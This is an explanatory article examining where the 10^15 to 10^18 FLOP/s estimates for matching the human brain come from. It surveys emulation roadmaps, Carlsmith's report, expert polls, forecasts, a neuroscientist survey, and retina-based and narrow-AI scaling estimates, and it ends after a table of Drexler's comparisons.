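# How much computing power would match the human brain: the 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s range and the expert views behind it

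## What the 10^15 and 10^18 figures claim

The human brain produces behaviour by passing electrical and chemical signals among roughly 86 billion nerve cells. Since at least the 1950s, scientists have tried to work out how fast a digital computer would have to run to match it. Many now express this speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), a standard measure of computer speed. A common claim in forecasts about artificial intelligence is that about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations each second, is enough for human-level intelligent behaviour. According to the same claim, at most 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much, would be needed unless the computer must also simulate the brain's biochemistry (the shifting concentrations of molecules inside its cells).

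Both numbers appear in a table in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that followed an Oxford workshop. The table estimates the computing power needed to simulate the brain at successive levels of detail: 10^15 FLOP/s for groups of neurons, 10^18 for individual firing neurons, 10^22 for the electrical currents within each neuron, and 10^25 for a model that also tracks molecules in the cells. The common claim reads like a summary of these estimates, but it omits the 10^22 figure. So 10^18 is an upper limit only for someone who thinks a simulation can leave out the currents within each neuron as well as the molecules.

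Forecasters want such a number because computer speed is one of the few things in AI that they can measure and extrapolate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts on when available hardware would match the brain. The most thorough treatment came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gathered the evidence, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used it to estimate when people could afford to train various kinds of AI system.

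Other writers divide total computing power by an assumed figure for one brain or mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects the total capacity of AI chips and converts it into a number of artificial minds by assuming how much computing each one needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) expresses a civilisation's computing in brain-equivalents of 10^16 FLOP/s each, but cautions that this unit is a convention and does not imply that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

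### Neurons, spikes and the basic multiplication

A floating point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10^5. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour performs a total of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. When writers drop the "/s", the rate can be mistaken for a total.

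A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane crosses a threshold, a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon. The axon's branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses, and the brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of these. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates count these events. In the simplest model, each one takes about one FLOP, which adds the weight to the receiving neuron's running total.

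Nearly every estimate that starts from the brain's parts then has the same form:

FLOP/s = number of parts × updates per second × operations per update

For example, the physicist Max Tegmark used round numbers in his 2017 estimate. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each to get 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires once a second and each spike through a synapse counts as one operation, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s.

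A tenfold change in any factor changes the result tenfold. If neurons fire ten times a second, the estimate becomes 10^16. If each event also takes a hundred operations to model, it becomes 10^18. Together these changes move the estimate from the bottom of the range to the top without any new theory of how the brain works. The choice of what counts as an update matters just as much. Tegmark's estimate counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation might instead recompute every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. If it did so every millisecond, his 10^15 synapses would require 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who counts spikes, admits that this choice "is doing a lot of work" in his numbers.

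Sandberg and Bostrom count ticks. Their four middle rows work out as follows.

| What the model represents | Parts | Updates per second | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, averaged over time | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10 | 10^18 as printed; the factors give 10^19 |
| Electrical state of small segments of each neuron | 10^15 segments | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^22 |
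| The same, plus concentrations of molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^25 |

The mismatch in the second row, which Carlsmith also noticed, is a problem for treating 10^18 as a firm limit. It would matter more if the inputs were accurate to better than about a factor of ten.

Carlsmith lists nine simple spike-counting estimates from 1989 to 2017, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17 (not all in units of FLOP). They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates used. Several are near 10^15 or 10^16, but that agreement should be less reassuring because the estimates share a method, and if the method is wrong, they are all wrong.

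*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) still uses this calculation and arrives at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each updated 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, at 1,000 to 10,000 operations per update. The update rate is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the pause it needs after each spike. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. Using his rate instead would lower the paper's estimate by a factor of at least 1,000.

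### Four questions in the same unit

People use these FLOP/s estimates to answer four different questions: how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, what the smallest sufficient amount is, how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain, and how much computing power it would take to emulate a particular person's brain.

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. By a task he means turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. It doesn't matter how the machine does this or whether it has any experiences along the way. He uses an analogy to distinguish his question from related ones, such as what the minimum is. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, you wonder whether you have enough bricks, and the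 only bridge you can study is an old one nearby. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

Now suppose the old bridge is steel. With some engineering, you could still work out how many bricks would do the same job. But you can't calculate how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to until you know what the comparison is for.

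The computing power sufficient for a task can be far more than the minimum needed. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head occupies a great many neurons, but a computer does it in one FLOP. The gap may be smaller for tasks that brains evolved to do, which do not include long multiplication. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If he is right, we could learn a good deal about the minimum by counting what the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

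Emulation requires more than matching the brain's performance on tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom define it as scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation of an individual should keep most of that person's memories and skills, and it must do so by copying the brain's internal workings. The computing power needed therefore depends on how much internal detail matters, which nobody knows. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason.

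According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that 10^16 calculations per second would give the functional equivalent of every brain region, but that emulating the brain would take 10^19. He based the higher figure on a thousand calculations for each of the brain's 10^16 synaptic events per second.

Even if emulating the brain takes a great deal of computing power, that does not show that human-level AI is out of reach. A commenter in the forum thread *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* makes this objection to Tim Dettmers, who had put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s. The computing power needed to emulate the brain is an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, but an argument that such AI is impossible requires a lower bound. The commenter suggests finding one by timing a human simulating a computer by hand. This gives a valid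 lower bound, but the commenter concedes that it is rather useless.

The two ends of the popular range are estimates of different quantities. The claim "10^15 is enough for intelligent behaviour" is about how much computing power is sufficient to perform tasks, while "10^18 unless biochemistry matters" comes from thinking about emulation. The second figure is an upper limit on what intelligent behaviour requires only if we also assume that a faithful copy of the brain could do whatever the original does. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) instead reports 10^18 as the median of the estimates collected by AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, so about half of those estimates are at or above the supposed maximum.

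Even careful readers confuse these questions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) presents Carlsmith's results as an estimate of the "computation occurring in the human brain", which he took care not to estimate.

### Carlsmith's four concepts of "brain FLOP/s"

Carlsmith began his project expecting to find an agreed meaning for phrases like "the FLOP/s of the brain", but he ended up doubting that there is one. In an appendix, he sorts the candidate meanings into four groups and finds a problem with each.

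The simplest reading of these figures could be that they estimate the minimum FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Brains and existing AI systems give only indirect evidence about that minimum, since both may be far from the theoretical limit of efficiency. Knowing it might help predict what a superintelligence could do with a given computer, but would help very little in predicting when human engineers could do the same.

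One could instead require the machine to work in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like without being arbitrary. A machine could split its work between two hemispheres as the brain does, then compute everything inside each hemisphere by the most efficient method available, however unlike the brain's. If that is too loose, the standard might require a model of every neuron, or even every ion channel. Carlsmith points out that the same problem arises for machines we understand completely. An old microprocessor running the game *Donkey Kong* is at once a set of transistors, a set of logic gates and a set of adders, and none of these descriptions is the only correct account of how it plays.

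He also proposes testing a definition by applying it to an ordinary computer, where it should give the FLOP/s the computer actually performs. Brain-like definitions tend to fail this test. Simulating a chip transistor by transistor, for example, would take vastly more operations than the chip itself performs.

A different restriction is to count only systems that could be found through human engineering, machine learning or a search like evolution. Carlsmith prefers to use the FLOP/s of the first such systems that humans build to do the tasks, because that bears most directly on when AI will arrive. But estimating it requires knowing what different research programmes and training methods will produce, which is most of the problem of forecasting AI.

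The remaining group consists of other analogies with computers. The number of operations the brain performs per second depends on what counts as an operation, since the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses. Carlsmith takes another version more seriously, which is the least FLOP/s that would cover any task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could *program* the brain to do. That version passes his check, but it requires him to distinguish programming a brain from rebuilding it into a different device.

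### What FLOP/s leaves out

Even a correct FLOP/s figure would specify only how fast a computer must do arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes throughout that the computer also has enough memory and can move data fast enough, but he warns that these are often the real bottleneck in practice. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. He lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the network's wiring whenever it was needed, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days.

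The V100, the graphics chip Carlsmith used for comparison, illustrates the same point. Ten V100s can in theory supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but holding the brain's synapses in on-chip memory would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of them, assuming one byte per synapse.

The FLOP is also an imprecise unit. A digital circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs about 3,000 transistors, while one for 32-bit numbers needs more than 20,000, and either multiplication may be counted as one FLOP. Carlsmith's estimates also assume that multiplying by zero takes no computation. On ordinary chips it does, and one manufacturer estimates that 50 to 98 percent of the multiplications in neural networks are wasted in this way.

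The 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s figures are for running a finished system, not for training one. Someone with a machine fast enough to run a human-level program would still need the program. In machine learning, the program comes from training, which takes far more computation than a single run. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

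### Where opinion divides

There are four broad positions on the range. The lowest is that even 10^15 is more than needed. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound" for artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. Others treat 10^18 as the ceiling because they think a model of every neuron and synapse, updated about every millisecond, would capture everything that matters to behaviour. A fourth group thinks 10^18 is too low, suspecting that the dendrites, or the molecular machinery inside the cells, perform computation that such a model would miss.

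## What experts were asked and what they answered

No known poll of experts produced the range of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The closest thing to one took place in Oxford in 2007, but the participants addressed how finely a computer model must copy the brain, not how much computing power would match it. The other evidence about expert opinion consists of lists of published estimates, forecasts by volunteers, one researcher's conversations with scientists, and a 2024 survey of neuroscientists about memory.

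### A vote on how much detail matters

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop on whole brain emulation on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including the neuroscientist John Fiala, the nanotechnology researchers Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord.

Emulation is practical only if there is some scale below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation" and give the example of an ordinary computer, whose behavior you can copy by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the exact currents in its wires. Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off like this, or where it would be. At the workshop, Fiala proposed a series of possible levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted and combined with estimates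 of computing speed.

| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Standing in the 2007 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and information processing, as in early AI programs | no estimate | outside the consensus |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | no estimate | outside the consensus |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, averaged over time | 10^15 | outside the consensus |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | consensus |
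| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | consensus |
| 6 | Level 5 plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | consensus |
| 7 | Level 6 plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | outside the consensus |
| 8 | Level 7 plus the ways proteins join into larger complexes | 10^27 | two participants thought parts of it might be needed at first |
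| 9 | Level 8 plus where those complexes sit in the cell | 10^30 | same two participants |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 10^43 | outside the consensus |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | outside the consensus |

The attendees answered an informal poll on the resolution that emulation would need. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the consensus "appeared to be" levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about high-level models. Two others suggested that an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least initially, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5.

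Nobody in this poll gave a number of FLOP/s, but converting their answers using the table gives a consensus of 10^18 to 10^25. The popular range of 10^15 to 10^18 fits two neighbouring rows of the table, and only the 10^18 row falls within that consensus. The only recorded answers that might support the 10^15 row came from the two optimists. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves thought it "perhaps less likely" that the cut-off would lie at the level of minicolumns, which are small columns of neurons in the cortex.

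The poll was also rough. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people answered, how the question was worded, or what the emulation was supposed to achieve. The goal could easily change the answer, and their report distinguishes a model that behaves like a typical human from one that behaves like a particular person. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer to include everything that ion channels, proteins and random events at synapses contribute to its computation. Others wanted at least level 5 for an individual. Someone who only wanted a machine to do human work might have accepted a lower level.

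It is similarly unclear whether the first emulation or a later one is meant. The first builders may have to include unnecessary details because nobody will yet know which ones they can drop. For the two participants who mentioned levels 8 and 9, this distinction changes the required computing power by a factor of at least 10^5, the gap between level 8 and level 5.

Sandberg (2014) used the poll in a forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, which simulated 100,000 possible futures and drew the required level of detail at random in each. He centred the distribution on the workshop consensus, which he placed "somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side", with a variance of one level. If that means a normal curve centred exactly on level 5, then level 3 or coarser gets about 7 percent of the probability and level 4 another 24 percent. Under his assumptions, computing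 power was the last requirement met in 56 percent of the simulated futures, and the median arrival date was 2064, provided emulation ever arrives. He describes the inputs as his own guesses and advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, put most of his probability distribution above 10^18 FLOP/s. In his 2016 essay on energy use, he recalls that he once used 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s "just to be on the safe side".

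The 2007 attendees' vote did not settle whether simulating circuits is enough to emulate a brain. At another meeting on emulation, Andregg (2023) suggested in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* that computing power may be less of an obstacle than people assume, especially if simulating circuits is enough.

### Lists of published estimates

The range is better seen as a summary of estimates, since no poll produced it. An appendix to the roadmap collects earlier estimates of the brain's computing capacity or of the demands of simulating it. They run from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The highest is based on treating microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, as memory devices that switch every nanosecond.

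One entry in the appendix matches the popular range exactly. It credits a 1996 estimate by Malickas, who assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 100 to 10,000 synapses and active 100 to 1,000 times a second. The lowest values give

10^11 × 10^2 × 10^2 = 10^15

synaptic operations per second, and the highest give

10^11 × 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^18.

There is no evidence that the popular claim comes from this entry, but the entry shows how one person can arrive at both numbers without consulting anybody, just by being unsure about two inputs. The calculation also assumes very high activity. With the firing rates Carlsmith considers realistic, it gives 10^12 to 10^15.

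The list is hard to summarise fairly because some entries count FLOP, while others count synaptic operations, bits or computer instructions. At least two entries also have internal problems. The one credited to Seitz gives 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second, which is 50 billion neurons multiplied by 40 spikes a second. Including the 20,000 synapses per neuron that the same entry mentions would raise the figure to 4 × 10^16.

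The other problem is that a figure of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which looks like independent support for the top of the popular range, is too low by a factor of 1,000. It comes from multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 electrical compartments per neuron and 1,200 operations per second per compartment. But Sandberg wrote in his 2016 essay that simulating one compartment for a *millisecond* takes 1,200 operations. A full second takes 1.2 million, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

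These corrections move the median of the list less than one might expect. Twelve entries give processing speed in some kind of operation or bit. If we ignore the differences in units and use the geometric midpoint of each range, their median is between 10^16 and 2 × 10^16. After both corrections, it is between 2 × 10^16 and 4 × 10^16. We shouldn't read much into this, because the median depends on which authors happened to publish and which of them the reviewers found.

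Four workshop participants, Merkle, Freitas, Fiala and Eugene Leitl, also have entries in the list. Merkle's estimate from the brain's energy use was 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and Freitas's was 10^14 bits per second, both well below the 10^18 at the bottom of the workshop's consensus. A model that copies how the brain computes can need much more computing power than the brain's own computation amounts to, so the gap doesn't mean they changed their minds.

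AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces the roadmap's list and puts the full range at 10^12 to 10^28. It also gives 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for the three levels that workshop participants found most plausible, which agrees with the reading of the poll above. AI Impacts warns that it hasn't reviewed the estimates and that some do not look credible even at a glance. The page first appeared as AI Impacts (2015) and was last updated in July 2019, but AI Impacts has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

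The median of 10^18 that Sandberg attributed to AI Impacts in 2016 is therefore hard to explain. The page gives no median, and the median of the twelve speeds in the roadmap's list is nearer 10^16. Adding the three workshop levels raises it only to about 3 × 10^16. Sandberg may have used a different version of the list or counted it differently, but 10^18 is not a robust median of the estimates.

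AI Impacts added its own estimate using a different measure of computer speed, traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS measures how quickly a machine can follow the connections in a network, which arguably resembles what a brain does when spikes pass between neurons. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. It then compared eight supercomputers and found that TEPS and FLOP/s rose roughly in proportion. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain would perform between about 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That falls within the popular range, but AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio.

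Later writers have summarized the same material differently. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, an explanatory video script by Liu and Writer, reports that Sandberg and Bostrom found other researchers' "best estimates" to be around 10^15 operations per second, but adds that the true number could be much higher if smaller parts of the brain matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites the roadmap and a 2021 paper for a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question has "no canonical answer". Someone who read only one of these summaries could easily think that the field had more or less settled on a number.

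Shiller writes that Carlsmith "surveyed a variety of existing proposals" before settling on 10^15. Carlsmith did review the proposals, but the word "surveyed" adds to the confusion because a reader could take it to mean that he had polled their authors.

### Forecasts of the number itself

A website called The Uncertain Future asked visitors how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain, "perhaps at an abstract level". Visitors answered by dragging a probability curve, and they could start from one of two ready-made curves labelled "Bostrom" and "Kurzweil".

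The Bostrom curve is centred on 10^19.3, or about 2 × 10^19, operations per second, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The centre comes from scaling up Blue Brain, a project that set out in 2005 to simulate a small column of cortex in great detail. The Kurzweil curve is centred on 10^14.5, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. It relies on attempts to work out what the hearing and movement-control parts of the brain compute. The two centres differ by a factor of about 60,000.

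If both curves are normal distributions, each puts less than a third of its probability in the popular range of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The Bostrom curve puts about 8 percent below the range, 26 percent within it, and 67 percent above it. The Kurzweil curve puts about 69 percent below the range, 31 percent within it, and almost nothing above it. Giving the two curves equal weight would put less than 30 percent of the probability within the range.

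It's doubtful how closely these curves reflect what Bostrom and Kurzweil believed. The site described them as its own "interpretation" of each man's views. It cites a 1998 paper by Bostrom for the Blue Brain figure, but the project did not exist then, so the figure must come from a later addition. The roadmap lists an estimate of 10^17 from the same paper. Kurzweil's own estimate of 10^16, from the 2005 book that the site cites, is about thirty times the centre of his curve.

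In March 2019, Aguirre (2019) posted *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers. The question assumes that by 2075 there will be a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, or some other computer system on a par with human intelligence. Forecasters estimate the FLOPS such a system would need to work at roughly human speed. A published estimate accurate to within a factor of five is to settle the question. Aguirre meant it more to collect estimates than to serve as a prediction contest.

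Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) had an early median forecast of 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The middle half of the probability ran from 3.9 × 10^15 to 4.1 × 10^20, a factor of about 100,000. By late 2025, the estimate from 127 forecasters was 9.9 × 10^16, about a sixth of the earlier median.

Both readings fall within the popular range, and they are probably its best support from people who were asked for a number. But the early forecast still gave a 25 percent chance that the answer would be above 4.1 × 10^20, about 400 times the top of that range. The forecasters are also self-selected, and they may not find out who was right until 2075, so they have little incentive to be accurate in the meantime.

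There is also some doubt about what they are forecasting. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. If the people answering the FLOPS question agree, their number is almost entirely a forecast about AI systems. Averaging it with the workshop's levels would be a mistake, because those levels describe the detail needed to copy a brain.

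### What neuroscientists disagree about

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith names 33 experts he consulted from outside his organisation, 25 of them in neuroscience and the rest in fields such as physics, economics and AI. Six more neuroscientists, whom he does not name, read or commented on a later draft. With the experts' approval, he published notes paraphrasing many of the conversations. This gives readers far more to examine than the Oxford poll does, but Carlsmith does not report a question put to all the experts or a count of their answers.

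He says he made no rigorous attempt to make the sample representative. The people he spoke to were partly those who were willing to discuss the subject or whom other interviewees had recommended, and he thinks these filters plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s requirements. The sample also overlaps somewhat with the earlier sources, since Hanson attended the Oxford workshop and Sandberg co-wrote its report.

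Carlsmith finds it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, partly because various experts were sympathetic to such estimates, though he notes that others were more sceptical. If his sample leans towards experts who favour low estimates, their sympathy supports his range less than it seems to. His figure of 10^15 is his own judgement after weighing the arguments, not an average of what the experts told him.

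Carlsmith found that the experts disagreed largely about where to put the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for strong reasons to add anything. Carlsmith's example is Markus Meister, who granted that complex chemical computation by proteins was theoretically possible. Others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for strong reasons to leave anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, said it was not yet settled how much could be simplified. He thought one should focus on the most conservative estimates of computing power when there is that much uncertainty.

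In this way, two people could agree on every experiment so far and still reach estimates many orders of magnitude apart. Carlsmith points out that anyone who starts with a strong view of the brain's complexity and demands proof to the contrary is unlikely to get that proof.

The experts agreed more on narrower points. Shaul Druckmann told him that, learning aside, most people think a single synaptic weight is enough to model a spike's immediate effect. It is harder to model what the neuron does with all its inputs together. Erik De Schutter said that there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a particular pattern of inputs into an output. Eve Marder said that you have to know what a circuit is for to know which of its details matter, and that nobody knows this for most parts of the brain.

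Better instruments might not be enough to settle this. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who both spoke to Carlsmith, tested some standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processed information. If these methods fall short on a chip that engineers fully understand, neuroscientists' intuitions about how much of the brain can be left out deserve only modest weight.

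Small animals offer a more direct test. Larson told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes more recent models of the worm that reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce known circuit activity. It is still unclear how much detail a model needs.

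*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the largest survey of neuroscientists on a related question. Between August and October 2024, the researchers invited two groups to answer 28 questions, mostly about the physical basis of long-term memory. Of the 312 responses, 33 came from people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 came from people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

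Of those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Taken alone, this result seems to support a model at level 4 of the Oxford ladder. But Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked which features someone would have to measure to read a memory from a static brain, and found no clear consensus on the critical scale. Most respondents thought this would require measuring structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the atomic details of molecules. Between those scales, a majority thought it would be necessary to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

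These answers are compatible if "mainly" allows exceptions, or if one would read a synapse's strength from its molecules. Some respondents who agreed with the majority commented that it could "go either way" or that their answer was "wild speculation".

The survey also asked respondents to imagine a perfectly preserved brain, together with recordings of brain activity from other members of the same species. They gave a median probability of 40 percent that someone could, in theory, use these to build an emulation that reproduced the original's memory-related behaviour. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded from that brain before preserving it. So many respondents seem to think that the wiring alone leaves out something about how the individual's cells behave.

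Experts were also asked a related question, how likely a preserved brain would be to retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but few answers were close to it, since they clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. A median FLOP/s estimate can be similarly unrepresentative when respondents start from different default assumptions.

Respondents expected a human brain emulation around 2125, about sixty years after the median date in Sandberg's 2014 model. The dates are not strictly comparable, because Sandberg's model assumes that emulation will eventually arrive, but the gap is still a reason not to treat people who attend emulation workshops as typical neuroscientists. The survey has its own selection problem, because only 12.1 percent of the engram researchers and 7.3 percent of the conference presenters responded. The invitation mentioned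 only the neuroscience of memory, so strong feelings about emulation probably didn't determine who replied.

None of the reported questions was about computing speed, and the answers are hard to convert into a FLOP/s figure. Where the brain stores a memory mostly affects how much data a computer must hold, while the number of operations per second depends on how often that data has to change. Suppose each of 10^15 synapses needed ten extra numbers to describe its molecules, and each number took one operation to update. Updating them once a minute would add under 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than the bottom of the popular range. Updating them 10,000 times a second, as in level 6 of the Oxford ladder, would require 10^20 FLOP/s.

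The majority view has a similar limitation, because even if synapses store every memory, it would still be unclear how much computation the dendrites do.

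## The case that less than 10^15 FLOP/s would do

Estimates near 10^15 FLOP/s usually come from counting spikes through synapses, while most lower estimates start from what a part of the brain does. If a program does the same job as a well-understood part, the FLOP/s it uses give a rough estimate for that part. Multiplying this by how many times larger the whole brain is gives an estimate for the brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Its main advantage is that it needs no theory of what happens inside a neuron, but it does need a program that does the same job and a way to estimate what share of the brain the part represents.

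### Scaling up from the retina

The best-known version starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, drew on his experience with robot vision, where detecting one edge or one movement in a video image took about 100 computer instructions. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Moravec treated each of them as reporting one such detection ten times a second:

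10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS, or 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

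His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was thinking of very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Later work that Carlsmith cites gives this idea some support, finding that about ten variables capture the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If that holds widely, a program could need much less computing power than counts of neurons or synapses suggest. Carlsmith did not pursue the idea, but he says it would top his list for further investigation.

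Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and the result of the check depends on which chess program is used. Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess far better than a human. If a program needs so little computing power, the same check would imply either that the figure for the brain is much lower or that Kasparov applied a much smaller fraction of his brainpower to chess.

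Nine years earlier, Merkle (1989) had made a similar estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. He also assumed 100 operations per detection, but repeated them 100 times a second, which gave 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled this up by the number of neurons. The retina has about 10^8, and the estimates he used for the brain ranged from 10^10 to 10^12, so his answer was 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The modern count of 86 billion neurons would make it just under 10^13.

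Merkle considered this in good agreement with Moravec's earlier work, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences between their estimates offset each other. Merkle's estimate of the retina's computation is ten times Moravec's, but he takes the brain to be at most 10,000 times as large as the retina, while Moravec takes it to be 100,000 times as large. Neither refresh rate is obviously right. People stop being able to tell separate images apart at about ten per second, but they can still see a light flicker at up to about fifty times per second.

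Merkle's separate estimate from energy use came out higher. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre by jumping between gaps about a millimetre apart. Merkle treated each stretch as a small capacitor that the impulse discharges, and calculated that one jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. He allowed the brain 10 watts for useful work:

10 watts ÷ (5 × 10^-15 joules per jump) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

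To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row, over a path of roughly 100 millimetres, or about one synapse per millimetre. He regarded the result as an upper bound on the brain's traffic. His overall range, 10^13 to 10^16, therefore allows for a requirement below 10^15 but doesn't establish one.

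### Drexler's comparisons with narrow AI

By the late 2010s, programs could do many brain-like tasks besides detecting edges. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, compared several of these programs with the brain in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute.

Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, could transcribe spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as a person, using about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler estimated that the parts of the cortex that handle sound and the meaning of speech make up at least 1 percent of the brain. He supposed that a task like Deep Speech 2's would use a tenth of that, or 0.1 percent of the brain. If 10^9 FLOP/s matches 0.1 percent of the brain, 10^12 FLOP/s would match all of it. He made the same kind of estimate for images and translation.

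| Task, at roughly human speed | Program's cost in FLOP/s | Share of the brain Drexler assumed | Implied figure for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Sorting images into 1,000 classes, ten a second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

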